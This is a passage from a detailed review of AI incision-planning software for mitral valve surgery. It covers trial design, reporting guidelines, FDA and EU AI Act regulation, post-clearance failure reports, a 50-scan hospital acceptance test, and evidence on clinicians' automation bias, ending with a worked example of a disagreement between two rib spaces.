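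Incision extensions made because of poor exposure would be a better outcome measure than conversions or clamp time, because they relate directly to the choice of incision. A silent trial would first have to establish how common they are.

Trials can also lose statistical power by including patients for whom the planner changes nothing. If the planner and the surgeon choose the same intercostal space in 80% of patients, only the other 20% can benefit. Suppose the planner halves the rate of poor exposure in that 20%, from 23% to 11.5%. The rate across all patients then falls only from 23% to 20.7%, and the trial needs about 5,100 patients per group. A trial could instead have the surgeon commit to a space before seeing the recommendation, and randomise only the patients for whom the two choices differ and the surgeon considers both acceptable. It would need about 170 patients per group, or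 about 1,700 patients screened.

This design also supplies the missing outcomes for the unused spaces, because the surgeon is randomly assigned to enter one of the two. It can't test recommendations that the surgeon considers unacceptable, which may include the planner's worst errors and its most original suggestions.

### What the reporting guidelines add

Several published guidelines cover parts of this testing. They don't set a pass mark for an incision planner, but following them would have changed some of the existing studies.

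Metrics Reloaded, a 2024 framework for choosing performance measures for image analysis, bases the choice on how the output will be used. For a planner, this means reporting boundary distances around the valve as well as Dice scores, and deciding in advance how to score a scan for which the software returns nothing. Under CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, researchers report who created the reference standard, how much the annotators differed and how they kept training and test patients apart. To complete it, a team would need to state which scans it used to train its valve detector, which the Rennes paper does not do.

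TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a probability, such as the risk of poor exposure. A tester who follows it checks whether predicted risks match what happens, for women as well as men. DECIDE-AI applies to the first small studies in which clinicians act on a system's advice. The tester has to record patients' outcomes, how often surgeons followed or rejected the advice, what went wrong, and how much training the surgeons had received.

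The IDEAL framework describes how a new surgical technique should progress from first use, through development and exploration, to a randomised comparison and long-term follow-up. In the exploration stage, several hospitals use the technique, agree on definitions and track how surgeons improve with practice. For an incision planner, the hospitals should use this stage to agree on what counts as poor exposure and how far a site can be from the ideal before the difference matters. The developers should also finish changing the software in this stage. If they retrain the network halfway through a randomised trial, the two halves test different systems, so the trial team should either freeze the version or record which version produced each recommendation.

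## Regulatory clearance, hospital acceptance and monitoring

A manufacturer can usually sell planning software without a randomised trial. The evidence regulators expect depends largely on the product's intended use, the purpose the manufacturer claims for it in labels, instructions and advertising. Regulators can therefore expect different evidence for two programs that run the same calculations if their manufacturers claim different purposes.

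### Displaying anatomy or recommending a cut

It can be hard to distinguish displaying anatomy from recommending a cut. A manufacturer could describe Di Perna's colour map of distances as a measuring tool. The Rennes prototype relies on similar geometry, but it can pick a single best point, which is plainly a recommendation. Its other output, the area of skin that meets the surgeon's own limits, could count as either a measurement or a recommendation.

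This gives manufacturers a reason to claim as little as possible. A company that sells the colour map as a display has to show that the distances are accurate, but does not have to show that short distances lead to good views. Surgeons might still cut wherever the map looks best. The patient's risk depends on how surgeons use the output, so a hospital should compare the cleared intended use with how its surgeons plan to use the software.

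### Routes through the FDA

In the United States, most software of this kind reaches the market through a 510(k) submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Programs that process and display medical images have many predicates.

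A program that recommends a heart incision may have no predicate, meaning a similar device already legally on the market. Its manufacturer could then use the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The FDA decides what testing and labelling the new type needs, and later manufacturers can use the first product as their predicate. The first incision planner to take this route would therefore influence the evidence expected of its competitors. If the FDA accepted agreement with one surgeon's choices as evidence, competitors could reasonably offer the same.

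In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device rules. One condition, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. An incision planner that reads a CT scan does not meet that condition.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption for clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that any software that analyses images directly still counts as a device. That would include software that analyses scans to recommend a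 single incision. Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*, reports that the FDA replaced the guidance again on 29 January. The condition about images is in the statute, so a change of guidance can't remove it.

Software that does not analyse the scan may still be exempt. Jung's formula for predicting poor exposure uses body mass index and four CT measurements. If a surgeon typed those five numbers into a calculator, the calculator would not analyse an image, so it might qualify for the exemption if it met the other conditions, including that the surgeon can independently review the basis for the result. The risk of a wrong prediction would be the same as if the software had taken the measurements itself.

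Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Under that guidance, the manufacturer of an incision planner would have shown three things: that angle and distance are related to exposure, that the software measures them correctly, and that its output achieves its purpose in real patients. Most published planning studies cover only the measurements. The FDA can still ask for evidence of the other two in an individual submission, but manufacturers no longer have this public guidance to help them anticipate the request.

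Two other FDA documents concern AI specifically. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, keep the two separate and report performance in different groups of patients. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A hospital could therefore receive a retrained model under the same clearance number.

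### What a clearance summary can leave out

The FDA publishes a short summary of most 510(k) clearances. A hospital should check it for the intended use, the predicate, the number and source of the test scans, the performance measures, and the limits the manufacturer set before testing. A summary can include good test results but no information about where to cut.

No one has reported submitting the Rennes system to the FDA, but suppose a company turned its segmentation network into a product that displays the ribs and heart. If the minimum average Dice score were, say, 90%, the product could pass with the network's score of about 94% on 66 test scans. A display product doesn't need a valve plane, so its FDA summary would have no reason to mention the full system's average valve-plane tilt error of 11.5°. The summary might also leave out rib numbering, and it would not cover the patient's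 position on the table or the surgeon's view of the valve.

Because an average can hide a few bad failures, the hospital should ask the manufacturer for the result on every scan, the worst cases, and how many scans it excluded before testing.

### Device class and the AI Act

European device law puts more weight on the decision that the software informs. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that supports treatment decisions is at least class IIa, on a scale from I to III. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm.

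A bad incision site can lead to a second incision or a conversion, which suggests that planning software belongs in at least class IIb. An assessor could argue for class III, because some converted patients die. Software that only displays anatomy for planning an operation would probably still be in at least class IIa. Manufacturers need approval for any device in class IIa or above from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the law.

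The need for a notified body also affects how software is classified under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, logging, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Hospitals that use these systems also have duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee them.

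The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its earlier date, 2 December 2027, is for the uses of AI listed in another annex to the Act. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

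A planner already on the market before August 2028 has to comply with the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a hospital could still be using an exempt planner in 2029. The exception gives manufacturers a reason to put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

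A planner that doesn't use machine learning could still fall under the Act. RT-PLAN applies three fixed criteria to anatomy that a person has traced, so it probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. But the Omnibus includes a list that assessors use to state which technologies they have expertise in, and one entry covers expert systems and AI based on search and optimisation. A program that searches the skin for the lowest score could fall under that entry even if it had learned nothing from data.

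### Whether device-law reform changes the date

The AI Act divides product laws into two sections. Products under Section A, including medical devices, must meet the high-risk duties directly. For products under Section B, the Act applies only to a limited extent, and legislators add its requirements through the product's own law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (December 2025) would have moved medical devices to Section B, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

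The European Parliament wanted a similar change in the Omnibus, but member states did not support moving all the product laws (Council of the EU, 2026). The final text moved only machinery. It lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Until the Commission does so, manufacturers have to satisfy both laws. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on avoiding duplication.

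The reform of device law was unfinished in December 2026. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* reports that in June the Council needed further work before it could agree a position. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws, have the Commission write AI rules specifically for devices, and let some updates go ahead without a complete reassessment. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before any negotiation with the Council.

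The committee's vote therefore left the date at 2 August 2028, but a finished reform could replace some of the duties before they begin. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, has argued for a single set of rules applied through device law. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both have a commercial interest, because manufacturers pay for assessments and testing organisations perform them. For an incision planner, the main question is whether the device-specific rules would keep the duties on logging and human oversight. The health committee wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and oversight for high-risk devices, which suggests it would keep at least some of these duties.

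### Failures reported after clearance

The best-known case is TruDi, a surgical navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the head. In 2021 its manufacturer, Acclarent, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, compared the reports the FDA received before and after the change. According to the version carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury in about three years before the AI was added, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

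That is a weak association, because the reports are unconfirmed and don't give the total number of operations that used TruDi. If surgeons used TruDi in ten times as many operations after 2021, ten times as many reports would be unsurprising. Lawsuits and news coverage can also prompt people to report events that they would otherwise have ignored. Ground News's summary of the investigation quotes the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, as finding "no credible evidence" that links the AI to injuries. Integra argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events happened. Patients who are suing allege that Acclarent lowered its safety standards, but neither their claim nor Integra's establishes what caused the injuries.

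Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports about AI devices, of which at least 115, or 8%, mention problems with software or algorithms. The share involving an AI fault could be higher, because people who file reports often can't tell whether the software was at fault, or lower, because a software problem may have nothing to do with the AI.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence of a fault, because a manufacturer has to identify a problem before it can correct one. Reuters reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls in a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that showed up quickly in use. But a recall can be a software correction for a fault that harmed nobody, and the fault may lie in a cable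 or a screen rather than in the AI.

Investigators could establish the cause of an injury more firmly for an incision planner than for many devices. If the hospital has kept the scan and the software version, they can rerun the software on the scan and measure the valve plane by hand to see whether the recommendation was wrong. They can then run the previous version on the same scan. If the previous version chose a good site and the new one did not, the update caused the bad recommendation, although any injury would also depend on the surgeon's decisions.

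Most bad recommendations would probably never reach a public database. A surgeon who finds the valve too low can open the next intercostal space and finish the operation, and nobody would consider the extra 20 minutes a device malfunction. An absence of reports to the FDA would therefore be poor evidence that a planner's recommendations are good.

### An acceptance test with 50 local scans

Magouliotis and colleagues sort heart-surgery AI into three levels: systems tested only on old data, systems that run on current patients without influencing care, and systems in clinical use with measured effects. The Rennes prototype is still at the first level. A hospital that bought a similar planner would have to check for itself whether it worked on the hospital's scans.

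The hospital can do much of its acceptance testing before any patient is at risk, by running the planner on scans from past operations. The scans should go from the hospital's archive to the planner by the usual route, because the transfer can lose a slice or change the brightness scale.

Suppose a hospital uses 50 scans. Thirty come from consecutive recent patients, including those with mediocre scans. Staff choose the other 20 because they are difficult, with four from each of these groups:

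- metal in the chest, such as sternotomy wires or a pacemaker
- a sunken breastbone or curved spine
- a greatly enlarged left atrium
- severe obesity
- a scan that cuts off the top ribs

Two surgeons independently mark every intercostal space they would accept for each patient, without seeing the planner's answer. The hospital counts a failure if the planner recommends, without warning, a space that neither surgeon accepts. It also counts a wrong rib number as a failure if it would send the surgeon into such a space. On a difficult scan, a warning or a refusal to recommend is a correct response. Because a planner could avoid every failure by rejecting every scan, the hospital allows no more than three refusals on the 30 ordinary scans.

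The hospital also agrees in advance when to stop the test. The table gives the chance that a planner would complete all 50 scans without triggering a stop under each of three possible rules. The failure rate is the average across this mix of scans, so it will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary patients.

| True failure rate | Stop at the first failure | Stop at the second | Stop at the third |
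|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |

Stopping at the first failure would reject most planners that fail in only 2% of scans. Stopping at the third would accept more than half of planners that fail in 5%. The hospital in this example stops at the second failure, so it would accept a planner with a 10% failure rate about one time in 30.

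Staff run the difficult scans first because they are the most likely to expose a fault. On the seventh scan, which lacks the first rib, the planner numbers every rib one too low and recommends the space it labels fourth. A surgeon counting the patient's actual ribs would then enter a space that neither reviewer accepted. On the sixteenth scan, an enlarged atrium tilts the valve plane and the planner picks the third space, although both reviewers would accept only the fourth or fifth. The test ends after this scan, with 34 scans unused.

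The hospital may be able to prevent the first fault by scanning more of the chest, but only the manufacturer can correct the second. Repeating the test, even with new scans, makes sense only after someone has found and corrected the cause, because a bad planner is more likely to pass by luck if it gets more attempts. A planner that fails in 5% of scans has a 28% chance of passing a single test, a 48% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and a 63% chance in three. The second test should include the two scans that failed and new scans of the same difficult kinds.

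Even if a planner had no failures in the 30 consecutive patients, its true failure rate in ordinary patients could still be as high as 9.5%. The test is a good way to reject a poor planner, but it includes too few patients to show that a planner is safe enough to use without a surgeon's check.

### New software and new scanners

Once the hospital has stored the 50 scans with the planner's answers, staff can run the same scans again when the manufacturer releases a new version. Any difference in the answers must come from the software. If the recommended site moves to another intercostal space in six patients, two surgeons need to review only those six, judging the old and new sites without knowing which is which.

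The hospital can compare the old and new versions on its stored scans only if the manufacturer tells it about every update, including those made under a predetermined change control plan. The purchase contract should require this notice and let the hospital keep the old version until it has finished the comparison. The manufacturer should not train its network on the stored scans, because the new version could then do better on them than on scans from other patients.

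A hospital that installs a new scanner can't use old scans to test how the planner performs on the new scanner's images. Scanning the same people on both machines would allow a direct comparison but give them a second dose of radiation. The hospital therefore has to test the planner on new patients, with two surgeons choosing acceptable intercostal spaces before they see the planner's answer. Twenty patients without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 14%, so this test is only a check for gross faults. A change in the scanning protocol, such as a different breath-hold, needs the same check.

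### Records to keep after introduction

Once surgeons start using the planner, the hospital should record a few facts about every patient whose scan the software processes, including those who then have a sternotomy. The software should save each recommendation automatically, because people tend to remember an incision site that worked as the one they had planned.

| Record | What it helps to detect |
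|---|---|
| Recommended site, software version and scanner | A change in recommendations after an update |
| Site the surgeon used, and the reason for any difference | Recommendations that surgeons don't trust |
| Exposure grade, from 0 to 3 | Poor views, including those that did not change the operation |
| Extension of the cut or a second space, and the reason | An incision that was too short or in the wrong place |
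| Conversion, and the reason | Serious consequences |

Overrides give the earliest warning because they are common. If surgeons normally choose a different space from the one advised in 20% of patients, the hospital would expect five overrides in 25 operations. Ten or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, which would justify an investigation. The cause might be a software update, a new scanning protocol or a new surgeon with different habits. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because either the advice is good or surgeons have stopped checking it.

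More serious outcomes take far longer to reveal a problem. To detect a rise from a known rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁, a hospital needs roughly

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

operations, with the same error limits as in the trial calculations. The table applies this to a hospital that performs 100 small-incision mitral operations a year.

| Rise to detect | Operations needed | Time at one hospital |
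|---|---|---|
| Poor exposure, from 23% to 33% | 150 | 1.5 years |
| Any conversion, from 2% to 4% | 480 | 5 years |
| Conversion for poor exposure, from 0.17% to 0.35% | 5,700 | 57 years |

At the lowest rate, from Kofler's registry, the hospital would expect about one such conversion every six years. If the planner doubled the risk, the hospital would expect one every three years, and no surgeon could tell the two rates apart from experience. The planner would also probably have gone through several versions in that time.

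Twenty hospitals of the same size could collect data on 5,700 operations in just under three years. They would need to use the same definitions of exposure and conversion and record the software version for every patient. An existing registry such as Mini-Mitral could add the recommended incision site and the software version to its data form. The hospitals would still have to allow for surgeons' growing experience, which could hide harm caused by the planner.

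## Checking and overriding a recommendation before the operation

A hospital can need years of records to discover that its planner is harming patients. In the meantime, patients depend on their surgeons to notice and reject bad recommendations. Experiments in other branches of medicine show that clinicians often accept wrong advice, or overlook what the software missed, because a machine produced the answer, a tendency called automation bias.

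No published experiment appears to have given surgeons a wrong recommendation for the incision site, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in incision planning. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors reading medical images.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The largest effect was in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

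| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice, because the advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than it would be in a usable product, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

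Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied how radiologists responded to real mistakes by a commercial program. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 MRI scans, once with the program's marks and once without. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly normal 63% of the time when they could not see the marks and 23% of the time when they could. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among the three moderately experienced readers, a drop that chance could explain, and stayed at 63% among the three most experienced. The program also raised the least experienced readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, the largest gain of the three groups.

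Software can also mislead users when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without the AI. Similarly, if an incision planner usually warns about a very deep valve, a surgeon may take the absence of a warning to mean that the valve is not very deep.

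When a clinician and the software make the same mistake, the software did not necessarily cause it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, while the other 12 went from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses were right, so those 12 were at least 31% of the right ones. Across the trial, 477 diagnoses improved with AI and 32 got worse.

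A knee study had a similar balance of benefit and harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians on 200 ligament cases from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 per 100 readings. Overall, using AI reduced errors by about nine per 100 readings.

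*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. A surgeon planning a real operation has expertise and a strong reason to check, which should reduce the bias. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts doing a familiar task.

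### Experience, training and explanations

Experience protected readers in the mammography and aneurysm studies, but it made no significant difference in *AISIM*, a study of an AI tool for reading medical images. Even when all three of the tool's top suggestions were wrong, the odds that a doctor's diagnosis matched the AI's were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it.

In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real injuries, some with an AI overlay. On one video, surgeons with a specialist certificate recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons from their usual way of searching.

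Leivaditis and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which heart surgeons rated five language models' answers to complex cases. When the surgeons later saw expert answers, they changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. They had accepted plausible but wrong reasoning more often than they had rejected good reasoning.

General training in AI may not keep clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course. Those whose AI suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Warnings can also fail. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading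 chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Explanations have also had disappointing results. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested 86 intensive care doctors, who chose drug doses for patients described on a screen. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations were unrelated to how much the explanations affected them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

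Displaying a planner's rib labels and valve plane helps the surgeon verify its recommendation. The planner calculates the incision site from them, so a visible fault in either is a fault in the recommendation, and the surgeon can compare both with the original scan. Software typically generates a heatmap or written justification after it has reached an answer, and the justification may not reflect the calculation.

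The order in which surgeons see the images and the AI's recommendation may also matter. Kim's readers had to look at the AI's marks before the unmarked images. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The losses were much smaller than in the mammography experiment. This may be because people who commit to an answer first are less easily misled, but the evidence is weak because the tasks and participants also differed.

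### Rejecting good advice and losing skill

A surgeon determined not to trust the software may reject correct recommendations. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this explanation.

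Surgeons can also lose benefits by ignoring a planning tool. Leivaditis and colleagues report that ten chest surgeons planned 140 lung operations with and without three-dimensional models built by AI. With the models, they made 35% fewer errors in choosing the procedure and took 25% less time. In a separate comparison of 1,197 patients, surgeons carried out the planned operation more often when they had used such models, but patients' outcomes were largely the same.

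Whether overriding does more harm than good depends on who is right more often when the surgeon and the planner disagree. Suppose the planner chooses a good space between the ribs in 90 of 100 patients and the surgeon does so in 85. Both are right in 80 patients, and both make the same mistake in five. They disagree in the other 15, where the planner is right in ten and the surgeon in five. A surgeon who overrode the planner at every disagreement would avoid five bad recommendations but reject ten good ones. Nobody has measured these numbers for an incision planner, and the surgeon could just as well be right more often.

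Counting correct and incorrect overrides would also require a reliable way to decide whether the surgeon or the planner was right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school students classify 50 knee X-rays with and without AI. Measured against the public dataset's labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. A radiologist and two trainees then reviewed the images and found 23 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Surgeons and planners probably also disagree most often in patients for whom two intercostal spaces are about equally good, so counting those overrides as right or wrong would not mean much.

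There is less evidence that using AI weakens a doctor's own skills. Sánchez found only one direct study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In bowel examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* states that nobody has yet established such an effect on manual skill in heart surgery.

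An incision planner would be more likely to weaken a surgeon's skill at reading chest CTs than their skill at operating. The surgeon still needs to read CTs well when the software fails or gives a doubtful answer. Making a plan before seeing each recommendation keeps the surgeon in practice. It also gives the hospital a record of unaided plans, so a second surgeon can review a sample each year to check whether the surgeon's planning is getting worse.

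### The check, step by step

The team should do this check at least a day before the operation, while they still have time to repeat a scan or ask a colleague. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made its effects more severe. No one has tested the following sequence as a whole. The experiments above indirectly support the first step, and most of the other steps are inferred from known errors in planning software.

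1. The surgeon makes a plan from the scan before opening the recommendation, and records the preferred space, any other acceptable space and the reasons. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that changes from right to wrong come to light.

2. A team member confirms the patient's identity, the date of the scan and the side of the body. An old scan may show a smaller heart, or predate an operation. A mirrored model is usually easy to spot, because the heart and liver appear on the wrong sides. This is ordinary surgical caution, and no planning study has tested it.

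3. The surgeon views the labels as outlines over the original slices, paying most attention to the left atrium and the ribs near the recommended site. A smooth three-dimensional model can hide a place where the software has joined two ribs. This step is inferred from known segmentation errors.

4. Someone who has not seen the software's rib numbers counts the ribs from the top and names the two that border the site. The numbering errors are well documented, but nobody has measured how many of them a second count would catch.

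5. The surgeon inspects the valve plane in two slices through the middle of the valve, at right angles to each other. In each slice the plane appears as a line, which should pass close to the points where the leaflets attach on both sides. One slice is not enough, because a plane can look correct in one view and be badly tilted in the other. Across a ring 30 mm wide, each millimetre of mismatch between the two sides means about 2° of tilt. Some mismatch is normal, because the real ring isn't flat. This step is inferred from the Rennes errors.

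6. The surgeon changes the weights for distance and angle, then tilts the valve plane by 11.5°, the Rennes system's average error, towards the head, feet, front and back. If the recommended space changes, the recommendation is unstable. Without a tilt control, the surgeon can estimate the result by hand, because a tilt of 11.5° moves the line of sight at the skin by about a fifth of the valve's depth. This step follows from geometry, and no study has shown that it improves decisions.

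7. The surgeon reviews what the model leaves out:

| Left out of the model | How it can change the plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the right half of the diaphragm | It can block a low space and worsen the view | Measured association with poor exposure in Maastricht |
| Breast tissue | It shifts between the scan and the operating table, and limits where the surgeon can hide the cut | Inferred |
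| Earlier surgery on the heart or chest | Grafts, wires or missing ribs can rule out a route | Inferred |
| Adhesions, scar tissue that sticks the lung to the chest wall | They can keep the surgeon from reaching the heart, and CT can miss them | Reported cause of conversion |
| Arteries that will take the heart-lung machine's tubes | Severe calcium or narrowing can rule out the small incision altogether | Selection criteria of Heuts and colleagues |

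Some risks visible on the scan don't depend on the choice of rib space. The circumflex artery, which supplies part of the heart muscle, runs close to the mitral ring, where a stitch can block it. Kruse, Hamiko and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced imaging preparation for endoscopic mitral valve surgery*, measured this distance in 315 patients. It was under 4 mm in 74 of them. Two of those 74 had a blockage, and none of the others did. Two cases are too few to estimate the risk precisely, but a surgeon should know about a close artery even if every planned incision site is excellent.

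### When to override

Faults that void the output include the wrong patient or side, an outdated scan, a scan outside the manufacturer's stated limits, a missing or merged rib beside the site, and a valve plane that clearly misses the ring. The team should correct the fault and run the software again, or plan by hand. A void recommendation doesn't support the surgeon's plan even if the two agree, because the agreement may be coincidence.

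If only the rib number is wrong, the team can renumber the ribs by hand and still use the spot marked on the model, as long as the software did not use the numbers to choose that spot.

Other disagreements call for a second opinion. If the labels are correct but the surgeon and the software choose different spaces, another surgeon should mark every acceptable space on the scan before hearing either answer. The same applies if one of them favours a small incision and the other a sternotomy. A radiologist is the better person to ask about disputed anatomy, such as which rib is which or where the valve's ring lies. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, cites evidence, none of it about incision planning, that effective teams are less likely to cling to a first impression or look only for findings that support it.

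The surgeon should keep the original plan if it depends on something the model leaves out, or if the second opinion doesn't settle the disagreement. No published planner has been shown to choose sites that give better exposure than a surgeon's own, so there is no reason to prefer the software's recommendation when the disagreement remains unresolved. The surgeon should still change the plan if the check reveals a mistake in it, such as a miscounted rib.

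A well-validated planner would deserve more weight. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a strongly validated system without a defensible reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically. Habit, such as "I always use the fifth space", would then be a poor reason to override. A better reason would be specific to the patient and open to checking by a colleague, such as "the left atrium lies opposite the fifth space".

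### A disagreement between the fourth and fifth spaces

An invented patient has a leaking mitral valve 120 mm deep. The surgeon's recorded plan is to enter through the fifth intercostal space. The surgeon would also accept the fourth, but has ruled out the third because it lies above the left atrium and the sixth because it is too close to the diaphragm. The software recommends the fourth. Checks of the identity, labels, rib count and valve plane find no fault.

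The line of sight meets the chest wall 4 mm below the middle of the fourth intercostal space. The middle of the fifth space is 22 mm below the middle of the fourth. The surgeon now tilts the valve plane.

| Tilt of the valve plane | Where the line meets the chest wall | Nearest space |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 mm below the middle of the fourth space | Fourth |
| 3.3° towards the feet | 11 mm below | Fourth and fifth tied |
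| 11.5° towards the feet | 28 mm below | Fifth |
| 11.5° towards the head | 20 mm above | Third |

A tilt of 3.3°, less than a third of the system's average error, is enough to remove the preference for the fourth space. The surgeon could not rule out this tilt by eye, because it amounts to less than 2 mm across the valve's ring.

The recommendation is only weak evidence of which space is nearest. If errors are equally likely in every direction, follow a bell curve and average 11.5°, a rough calculation gives the recommended fourth space about a 42% chance of being nearest, the fifth 29% and the third 19%. Once the surgeon has ruled out every space except the fourth and fifth, the fourth has about a 59% chance.

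The surgeon's own choice is also evidence, and it outweighs the software's if the surgeon reached it independently and picks the better of two neighbouring intercostal spaces more than 59% of the time. This threshold assumes that the nearer space is the better one. Nobody has measured how often surgeons pick the better space, so the team should read the output as "fourth or fifth, undecided".

When a result is this uncertain, it would be more useful for an incision planner to display both spaces and the tilt at which the answer changes than to hide the result, because the surgeon could then prepare for either space. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions helped overall but led clinicians to miss more cases.

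In this patient, a second surgeon who has seen neither answer accepts both spaces and slightly prefers the fifth. The team plans to enter the fifth and prepares for the fourth as well. No study has tested these preparations, which follow from the anatomy:

- The surgeon counts the ribs again on the operating table, marks both spaces, and centres the skin cut over the fifth rib, which lies between them. Either space is then within reach through the same cut.
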